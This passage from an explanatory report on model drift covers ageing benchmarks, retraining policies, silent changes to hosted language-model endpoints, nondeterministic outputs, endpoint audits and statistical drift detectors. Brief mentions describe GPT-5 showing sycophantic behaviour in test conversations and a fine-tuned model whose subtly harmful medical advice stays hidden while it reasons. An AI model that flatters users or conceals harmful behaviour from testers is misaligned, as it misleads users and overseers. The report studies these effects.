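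However, the benchmark can't show how common ageing is, because Yao and colleagues included only tasks where performance dropped a lot, and the 20% is an average over those tasks. They left out a task on predicting precipitation, where models trained on earlier months scored 46.1% on later ones, close to the 47.6% scored by models trained on the mixture. They also left out a drug-discovery task because performance on it fell suddenly, and they wanted gradual change.

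Age alone doesn't predict the loss either. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, possibly because hairstyles had become more like the older ones again.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested 21 kinds of model on the same yearbook photos, using many training dates. Convolutional networks, which pick out small local details in an image, were the most accurate on photos from their training period, at up to about 93%, but lost nearly 14 points on later ones. The steadiest model, a small network with no built-in spatial structure, lost only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti explain that the details that best distinguish the sexes in one decade, such as hair and clothing, are the first to stop distinguishing them.

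The researchers advise companies to consider how slowly a model declines when choosing one, but a slow decline helps little if the model is inaccurate to begin with. On later photos, the convolutional networks still averaged about 79% accuracy, compared with 62% for the steadier model. They lost this advantage only at the largest time gaps, where every model did little better than chance. A company that retrains every year should probably choose the more accurate model.

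Holzinger and Colletti found little ageing in models that classify research papers. Most models lost about three points of AUC from a starting level of 97% or 98%. The task was easier than the one in Wild-Time, with seven categories instead of 172 and abstracts as well as titles. The models also worked from text that RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, had converted into numbers. A model "trained up to 2005" could thus benefit from words that RoBERTa had learned from later text, an advantage no company could have had in 2005. The test probably overstates how durable these models would have been.

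### Models that lasted

Proteins give a cleaner example of stability. *RegimeFormer* (2026) tested a frozen model that predicts how changes to a protein affect it, using laboratory results released after the model's training cut-off. The researchers measured how well the predicted ranking matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average change was −0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.007), well within the loss of 0.05 they had decided in advance to tolerate. Scores on individual experiments still moved in both directions. One likely reason for the stability is that protein chemistry stays the same from year to year, while the behaviour of shoppers and borrowers can change.

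Hospital models vary far more. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) reports on copies of commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the worst case, the AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, little better than guessing. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), clinical models trained on a single year of data lost 11.5% of their performance within two years on data from Duke, while models trained with the paper's own method lost 2.64%. A third, very cautious method lost 1.77% after eight years, but its worst-case performance was the poorest from the start.

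To anticipate change, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to predict the weights of the next model in a series trained on successive months or years, either by averaging the earlier models' weights or by extending their trend. Neither method consistently beat simply using the latest model. On news articles, a model trained only in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, than one updated every month.

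### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

A company can retrain at fixed intervals, or wait for an alarm that signals a change in the data or a rise in errors. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs. The model was a simple linear classifier, and each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the runs on artificial data, Dasari changed the correct answers halfway through. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, its average accuracy after the change was:

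| Retraining rule | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Alarm from ADWIN, a statistical drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did clearly better than the alarms under sudden and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where the correct answers switched back and forth, the alarms did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

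The threshold alarm lost mainly because it wasted its retraining budget. When retraining was quick, the alarm responded to random noise and used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. Its accuracy under sudden drift was then 49.3%, about the same as never retraining. When retraining was slow, accuracy rose to 71.7% because the alarm couldn't trigger a new retraining while one was in progress, so some of the budget was left. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual drift altogether.

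This design favours retraining on a schedule, because with a fixed budget and a change at the midpoint, about half the scheduled retrainings are always left when they are needed. A company that can pay for another retraining next month would lose less from a false alarm.

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Dutch bank ING, had no such cap. It tested a model that forecasts the processor time and memory the bank's computers will need, on 16 series of real measurements over about nine months. Without any retraining, the error in most series stayed roughly constant, although memory forecasts for five of the eight machines gradually got worse. Compared with monthly retraining, retraining after a drift alarm cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecasts improved for seven series, got worse for eight and stayed the same for one, and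 most of the changes were smaller than 6%.

The exception was a machine whose load changed briefly and often. Its memory forecasts were 19.2% worse with retraining after an alarm than with monthly retraining. The detector had to collect new reference data after each alarm before it could work again, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suspect that it missed further changes in the meantime. They propose retraining machines like this one on a schedule and the rest after alarms. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) likewise reports similar accuracy for the two approaches on malware, and much better results from regular retraining than from none.

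The evidence therefore favours different rules in different conditions. Retraining only after an alarm saves work when harmful changes are rare and easy to detect, while retraining on a schedule is safer when changes are frequent or the alarm is unreliable. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the errors it would prevent. If retraining costs a lender $20,000 and each percentage point of error costs $5,000 a month, a new model that removes one point pays for itself in four months, and one that removes four points pays for itself in one month.

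Dasari found that when the model also learned a little from every new case, none of 54 comparisons showed that the choice made a difference large enough to matter in practice. But the simulated model received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), which deals with such delays, reports that a policy that learned from experience when to retrain did better than common rules, including a fixed schedule. That schedule retrained equally often, so the gain over it must have come from better timing.

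### When retraining makes matters worse

Retraining on too little data can make a model less accurate. In Dasari's runs on real loan records, a model that learned from every case was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and slightly less accurate, at 70.2%, with scheduled retraining. Accuracy fell because each full retraining used only a small store of recent loans and briefly discarded older knowledge. A short training period can also miss part of the year. When Vela and colleagues trained a weather model on three months of data instead of twelve, its errors varied more with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

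Some changes in the data need no response. While choosing datasets, Dasari tested a large file of card transactions in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but performance didn't consistently fall. An alarm on the inputs would have led a company to replace a working model and take on the cost and risk of a new release.

The worst case is a pipeline fault that looks like drift. If the lender whose web form switched to yearly incomes retrains on the new records, accuracy may recover. But once someone changes the form back to monthly incomes, the incomes fed to the retrained model are a twelfth of what they should be, so it rejects people who could easily repay.

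## Hosted language models observed over time

An ageing test requires access to a model's weights so that researchers can freeze them, and a company that rents a language model doesn't have that access. Its software sends a request to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a particular model, and gets text back. If the answers get worse, the company can't check directly whether the same model is still running. It can only send more requests and compare the replies.

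### Model names and dated versions

An alias is a model name that lets a provider swap versions silently. Kaplan (2026) warns in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a model that passes its safety tests on release day may therefore not be the same model a month later. A dated name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one release. A customer who uses a dated name can test the next release before switching, and has less reason to suspect a model change if quality suddenly drops.

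The date in a model's name doesn't specify the servers that run it, though. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) followed many endpoints in the second half of 2025. They detected no changes in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 but three in deepseek-chat-v3-0324, which also has a date in its name, as hosted by Fireworks. The DeepSeek model's weights are public, so any company can host it with its own chips and software. A host may also quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

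A provider can attach an old name to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the public changelog of Together AI, another host. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed the change.

Dated versions also expire. In 2023 OpenAI kept each one for only a few months before requiring developers to switch to another, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). A fixed version also does not protect against concept drift.

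### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the GPT-4 study summarised in the 2024 AI Index, compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers used OpenAI's dated versions, so they already knew that the models differed and wanted to find out how much an update changed the answers. Both models are no longer current, but the dispute about the results applies to any test of this kind.

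| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime or composite? | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| How many "happy numbers" are in this range? | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Code that runs as delivered and passes tests | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
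| The same code without the surrounding text | 50 | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Results on the other tasks also changed in both directions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but 22.1% in June, and its score on a US medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. On 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version tested the models on 500 numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", a change that looks like a collapse in accuracy on a test with only primes. In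 their view, both versions of both models were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the table shows the results. The June version scored 51.1%, close to the 50% that a model would get by always answering "composite", so the revised results support the critics on this point.

The March version's 84.0% does not prove that the model could test whether a number is prime, so it does not necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit gave no clue. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling every number with one of those endings composite and every other number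 prime would score about 84% on the revised test.

Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March version's answers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. But for 19,997, the model listed the primes it should test and then wrote that none divided it evenly, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues count this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to test the primes.

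The dispute over code was easier to settle. The first version of the paper counted only programs that ran as delivered, and GPT-4's count fell from 26 of the 50 problems in March to 5 in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which display it neatly on a web page but stop it from running. With the marks removed, GPT-4 solved 35 problems in June, compared with 26 in March. That difference of nine could be partly luck, but the fall from 26 to 5 is too large for that.

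### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor explain these results by distinguishing capability, what a model can do if someone prompts it well, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from its initial training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat for the same model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it mostly changes behaviour. Updates should therefore change how a model responds much more often than what it can do.

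Rewriting the prompt is one way to tell whether a model has lost a capability or only changed its behavior. If a new prompt restores the old result, the model still had the capability. In the prime number test, the prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so in about 638 characters on average, while the June version answered in about four. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) say in slides from October that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability.

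Formatting can also make a model appear to have improved. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The program's answers matched the correct ones 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In one March example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it because it wasn't in the expected format.

A change in a model's behaviour and a loss of capability may at first affect a business in the same way. If its software directly runs code that GPT-4 writes, formatting marks will break the software just as bad code would. But the business can remove the marks with one line of code, whereas it would have to replace a model that could no longer program.

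Behaviour can also stay the same when the underlying model has changed. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed 75%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share grew. So a customer could test a model with reasoning on, turn it off later to save money, and encounter a problem that the provider had introduced months earlier.

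### Identical requests, different answers

A tester needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary before calling a difference drift. They vary even at temperature 0, because batching changes the rounding errors. These errors are tiny, so they change an answer only when two words have almost the same score. If one word scores 10.001 and another 10.000, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order.

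Thinking Machines Lab recorded where this happened when it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each answer then continued from its own wording. The 1,000 answers ended up as 80 different versions, the most common of which occurred 78 times.

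The researchers then replaced the programs that do the arithmetic with versions that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving models. Customers of a hosted model benefit only if the provider uses such software.

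Suppose a customer uses the Feynman prompt to watch for provider updates. Ten runs on the first day have a 92% chance of all returning "Queens". If "New York City" appears a week later, it will look like an update, although the unchanged model produces it in 0.8% of runs. The customer would need 373 runs on the first day to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare answer at least once.

More often, a customer wants to know whether the rate of good answers has changed. The table shows roughly how many independent runs they need on each date to detect a real change 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

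| Share of runs with the expected answer | Runs needed on each date |
|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 50% | 40 |
| Falls from 80% to 70% | 290 |
| Falls from 99.2% to 95% | 250 |
| Falls from 80% to 75% | 1,100 |

A 5% false-alarm rate is fine for a single comparison, but continuous monitoring needs a much stricter rule, because at that rate a customer who checked every hour for a year would get about 440 false alarms.

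Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the tester samples the same model twice and checks that the measured difference is close to zero. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with the opinion poll. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance could explain only a small part of the 27%.

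### How outsiders detect a change

The simplest way to track a hosted model is to ask it the same questions at regular intervals and score the answers. *ChatLog* (2023) reports such scores for ChatGPT. On a test of recognising emotions in text, the score rose from 24.9% in June 2023 to 28.9% in July and fell back to 25.1% in September. On a reading test, it dropped from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. The scores moved in steps, with little change in the months between, as expected if the cause was provider updates rather than gradual ageing.

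*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a more dramatic change. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in a set of test conversations. In October, the model available under the same name showed about ten times as many positive behaviours as negative ones. The August figures came from the makers of the test, SpiralBench, and the October figures from the paper's researchers, so a difference in how the two groups ran the test could have contributed. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, which makes this less likely.

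Scoring a model's answers for correctness is expensive. Jacob Phillips's DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. A cheaper method tests only whether the answers still come from the same distribution as before. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with simple features of the text, such as word count and the share of long words.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two sources. They compare whole answers by counting how often two of them have the same token in the same position. If answers match much more often within each source than between the two, the sources probably differ. The tester can estimate how large a gap chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and measuring the gap after each shuffle.

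At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. False alarms alone would have produced one or two. These results show that some hosts served an altered version, but not when they altered it.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) questions the reliability of such tests. On smaller models, the test's chance of detecting a substitution was usually close to 5%, about the false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues had set. Different serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different. Such a difference matters to a researcher repeating an experiment, but it is a false alarm for someone checking only whether the model was swapped.

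Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use a third comparison. They send 800 short requests, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how far the new set is from an earlier one. In tests with hourly checks, the next check detected each change of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 checks.

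Some providers make detection much easier by returning log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to its most likely next tokens. These can reveal an update that lowers a token's probability from 60% to 55%, a change too small to see in a few sampled answers. The method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the single letter "x" as a prompt and one token in reply. In their laboratory tests, it detected as little as one training step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

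For the rest, Chauvin and his co-workers developed a method that needs only the output text. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, as they were when the Feynman answers diverged. At temperature 0, an unchanged model will sometimes return one token and sometimes the other, but even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one token stops appearing. Using one-token prompts, they found such ties on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

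### What two audits found

In the larger of their two audits, which used log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. For each hour, they compared the 24 responses before it with the 24 after. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and the log probabilities had moved by more than 1.0 on average (a factor of about 2.7 in probability). This strict rule was meant to prevent false alarms, but it must also have missed many of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

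The audit found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 also appeared on a paid version of the same endpoint, so the number of separate changes may be 35. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes. This suggests that they really were more stable, at least for customers who connect to the models directly, since the audit did not cover the ChatGPT app.

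Nobody outside the providers knows which of the 37 were real, so the audit's false-alarm rate hasn't been measured. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The audit also doesn't show that the models got worse. In one case, at the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights. Publishing the weights lets a customer see what a host should be running, but doesn't ensure that the host runs it.

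The 2026 audit by Chauvin and colleagues sent five near-tie prompts, three times each, to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, and compared the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times in 25% of cases, which would look like a broken tie. All five prompts would do this on only about one day in a thousand. The researchers also required at least four days of stable answers followed by at least four days of changed ones, which makes a false alarm from chance alone very unlikely. Changing traffic on the servers could still cause false alarms.

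Eight endpoints changed in this way. One was the Mistral model that Together AI had replaced, so the changelog confirmed that result. Two others served a DeepSeek model at hosts that may have made a similar swap. Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier audit. The higher rate doesn't show that providers had become less stable, because the second audit used a different method and favoured cheap endpoints.

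Leshin and colleagues found large differences between hosts of one model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, showed no change. At DeepInfra, nearly every check triggered an alarm, though DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. Hosts often spread requests over different kinds of machines, so each check may sample a different mixture. Leshin and colleagues accept that this makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

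In December, the team's system raised an alarm about another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. An outsider looking only at the answers could not have told this hardware change from a provider update. Most of the team work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring service, so they have an interest in showing that it is needed. Parasail's confirmation is better evidence than their own alarms.

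### Change within a conversation

Behaviour can also change during a single conversation or agent run, even when the model stays the same. The Feynman answers are a small measured case of growing inconsistency, with one version at token 102, two at token 103 and 80 by token 1,000. None was necessarily worse than the others, but Leshin and colleagues point out that small early differences can grow into large ones in a task with many steps.

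Errors can build up in the same way. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it never corrects, such as opening the wrong customer's file. After 10 steps about 10% of runs contain such a mistake, and after 50 steps about 39% do. A user who watches one long run will see the agent get worse, but the first step of a new run will be as reliable as before, whether it starts now or next month. This is a stability failure if it does harm, but not model drift, because nothing has changed between dates.

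Longer conversations can make a model seem to have changed when it hasn't. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from companies that use its monitoring software, found that the average request from a typical customer more than doubled in length within a year. If a model handles long requests less well, this growth would lower its average quality through data drift alone. To check for a change in the model itself, a team should compare requests of similar length from both dates. An average over whole conversations isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether behaviour changed as they went on. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, for example, reports that GPT-5 in the chat interface showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, but this average could reflect a steady rate or one that rose during the conversation.

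### Errors in live applications

Datadog also counted how often calls to language models failed in live applications. In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors were rate limits, which occur when a customer sends more requests than the provider allows. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and almost a third of those errors, nearly 8.4 million, were rate limits.

Rate-limit errors therefore fell from about 3% of all calls in February to about 0.6% in March, while all other errors fell from 2% to about 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from fewer rate-limit errors. With only two months of data, we can't tell which month was unusual. *Datadog says AI failures stem mainly from capacity limits* (Tarre, 2026) led with the February figures, although by the time it appeared in April, the March figures showed that capacity limits no longer caused most of the errors.

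The sample is more than a thousand Datadog customers. Datadog acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than most companies do and tend to take software performance seriously, so the error rates may not apply to other companies. Some calls are also repeats, because many programs automatically try again when a provider refuses a request, and one busy agent can produce dozens of errors while working on a single task.

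More importantly for drift, the figures count only errors that a server reports. A fluent wrong answer counts as a successful call, so the figures can't show how often answers got worse or what share of all failures came from capacity limits. When a provider refuses a request because of a rate limit, its system may be working as intended, but the customer still experiences a stability failure if an agent stops halfway through a refund.

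In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI may soon stop offering it to other software too, and the companies that use it would then have to switch by OpenAI's deadline. After that, they could compare the new model with GPT-4o only if they had saved enough of GPT-4o's answers.

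## Methods for detecting drift and how well they work

A company that runs its own model also needs saved data, because detecting drift means comparing the model's current inputs or outputs with earlier ones.

### One monitoring cycle

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how Amazon built a monitoring service for companies that run models on its computers. Their account is several years old, but it covers every step of a working system:

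1. The company chooses reference data, usually the data on which it trained the model.
2. The service collects a live window by copying the model's inputs and outputs and filing them by the hour. If the company later supplies the correct answers, the service matches them to the predictions.
3. Once an hour, the service computes statistics such as averages and the share of missing values.
4. It compares these with thresholds and sends an alert if one of them is out of range.
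5. Someone at the company works out what caused the alert.
6. The company repairs the data, retrains the model or decides to wait.

The service can compute an average without rereading every record, because each machine keeps a count and a running total, which the service adds up across machines and hours. An exact median is harder because it would require storing every value. Nigenda and colleagues found that customers were almost always content with an approximation between the 49th and 51st percentiles.

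An alert alone is rarely enough to decide what to do. In one example, an alert reports that the data have the wrong number of columns, and an operator realises that another team's software has stopped converting a category into the format the model expects. The quickest fix is to undo that team's release.

Two loan examples require different data to detect the problem. In the first, the lender makes age an optional field, and the monitoring service detects the missing values from the inputs alone. In the second, mortgage rates fall, so people can afford larger loans on the same income, but a model trained when rates were higher keeps rejecting their applications. The service detects this only by comparing the model's predictions with the correct answers.

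### Comparing old data with new

Lenders often compare old and new applicants with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input such as income into bins and calculates the share of applicants in each bin, once for the reference data and once for the live data:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share), summed over all bins

The population stability index is 0 when both samples have the same share of records in each bin. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis the rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Some teams set the alarm at 0.2 instead.

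In the loan example from the first section, 80% of applicants are low-risk and 20% are high-risk. If the shares move to 70% and 30%, the index is (−0.10) × ln(0.70/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.054. The model's error rises from 8% to 9.5%, but the index is still below the alarm threshold of 0.1. The high-risk share would have to reach about 34% before the index passed that threshold, and by then the error would be 10.1%.

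The index also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. If the high-risk share falls to 10%, the error drops to 6.5%, but the index is 0.081, higher than for the harmful change.

Small samples make the population stability index unreliable. With 10 bins, 50 live records and a much larger reference set, the index averages about 9/50, or 0.18, even if nothing has changed. Chance can also make the index low when the data has changed. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift for which the average index was above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated datasets gave a value below 0.25. The index is also infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two datasets.

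The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares past and recent data without sorting values into bins. For every possible income, an analyst compares the share of past applicants who earned that much or less with the share of recent applicants who did. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 40% of past applicants but 50% of recent ones earned $3,000 a month or less, the statistic is at least 0.10.

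Smaller differences become statistically significant as the amount of data grows. With a very large reference set and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a gap of 10 percentage points becomes significant at about 185 live records, and a gap of 1 point at about 18,500. A busy service would therefore get alarms about trivial changes. To prevent this, Amazon's version tests whether the gap is larger than a threshold the customer has chosen.

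Nigenda and colleagues describe that distance as the largest difference between matching bars of two histograms, whereas the usual KS statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose incomes fall into 20 bars, and each of the lower ten loses one percentage point while each of the upper ten gains one. The largest difference between matching bars is then one point, but the largest cumulative gap is ten points.

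The KS test compares the distribution of one input at a time, so it misses changes in how inputs are related. If large debts used to be spread evenly across incomes but now belong mostly to the poorest applicants, the distributions of income and debt may both be unchanged.

Wasserstein distance reflects how far values have moved. For a single input, it is the smallest average change that would turn the old distribution into the new one. Suppose a faulty form multiplies 1% of monthly incomes by twelve, from $3,000 to $36,000. The KS statistic can't exceed 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 1% of $33,000, or $330. However, a harmless $330 raise for every applicant would give the same distance. The distance also depends on the units, so a team can't use one threshold for both income in dollars and age in years.

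Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of the records for training and the other half for testing. If the old and new sets are the same size and the classifier is right much more than 50% of the time in testing, the data have changed. A flexible classifier can detect the new link between low incomes and large debts, but it needs plenty of data and can pick up unimportant differences. If the records include an application number that rises over time, the classifier will separate old from new perfectly even if the mix of applicants has not changed.

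### What input data can't reveal

If the mix of applicants stays the same but the model's error rate on high-risk ones doubles, overall error rises from 8% to 12%. The population stability index stays at 0 because the shares remain 80% and 20%. The KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance are also 0, and a classifier trained to tell old applicants from new ones would do no better than chance. Pure concept drift doesn't change the distribution of inputs, so no calculation on the inputs alone can detect it, however much data the lender collects.

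Monitoring the model's predictions can't reveal pure concept drift either, and neither can tracking which inputs the model relies on. Amazon's service ranks the inputs by importance and sends an alert if a similarity score between the old and new rankings falls below 0.9. Nigenda and colleagues say a change in this ranking can give early warning of lower accuracy even when the correct answers aren't available. But the ranking depends only on the model and its inputs, so it stays the same under pure concept drift.

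The score can also stay too high to trigger an alert when inputs change rank. It multiplies each input's original importance by 1/log₂(new rank + 1), adds the results and divides the sum by the sum for the original order. If the original importances are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debts and 0.2 for age, swapping income and debts gives a score of 0.91, which doesn't trigger an alert. Swapping income and age gives 0.81, which does.

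Several methods go further and estimate accuracy without new correct answers. They work only if some part of the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same. One such method is importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes as giving more weight to old cases that resemble the current ones. When the high-risk share rises to 30%, the lender multiplies each old high-risk case by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, and each low-risk case by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. The estimated error is then 9.5%, which is correct. The table shows how the estimate fares after other changes:

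| Change | Actual error | PSI | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| High-risk share rises to 30% | 9.5% | 0.054 | 9.5% |
| High-risk share falls to 10% | 6.5% | 0.081 | 6.5% |
| Error on high-risk applicants doubles | 12% | 0 | 8% |
| Share rises to 30% and error doubles | 15.5% | 0.054 | 9.5% |

The estimate is exact as long as P(Y|X) is unchanged, but it misses all the harm from concept drift. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) lists other approaches, including ones based on the model's confidence or on agreement between several models. These have a similar weakness, because confidence scores don't react to pure concept drift, and five models trained on the same old loans may all give the same outdated answer.

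Methods for estimating label shift rely on a different assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, meaning that cases with a given correct answer look the same as before. In the flu example, 90% of flu patients and 5% of other patients have a fever. If the share of all patients with a fever rises from 5.85% to 13.5%, a hospital can calculate that the share with flu has risen from 1% to 10%, without diagnosing anyone. But if another virus had raised the rate of fever among patients without flu from 5% to about 13%, the hospital would see the same 13.5% and wrongly conclude that flu had broken out.

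Detecting pure concept drift requires correct answers, which may arrive late. The number needed depends on which applicants the lender checks. The lender needs the outcomes of about 400 randomly chosen applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in overall error from 8% to 12%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it checks only high-risk applicants, for whom the model's error rate has risen from 20% to 40%, it needs about 36.

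The mix of cases checked must also be updated as the mix of applicants changes. A lender that reviews 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk applications every month will still measure an error of 8% after the high-risk share has risen to 30%, although the real figure is 9.5%. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital version of this problem and recommends monitoring inputs to learn when the sample needs updating. Input monitoring suits this purpose, which doesn't require input statistics to measure accuracy.

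### Tests on known changes

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need to know when the data changed. They usually make the change themselves.

In an influential early comparison, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered two standard sets of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some of one class. They then measured how often each method detected the difference at a 5% significance level:

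| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw images | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing the model's outputs worked best, and it is convenient because a company already has them. With 100 images, this method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. None of the shifts changed the correct answer for a given image, so the tests did not measure how well any method detects concept drift.

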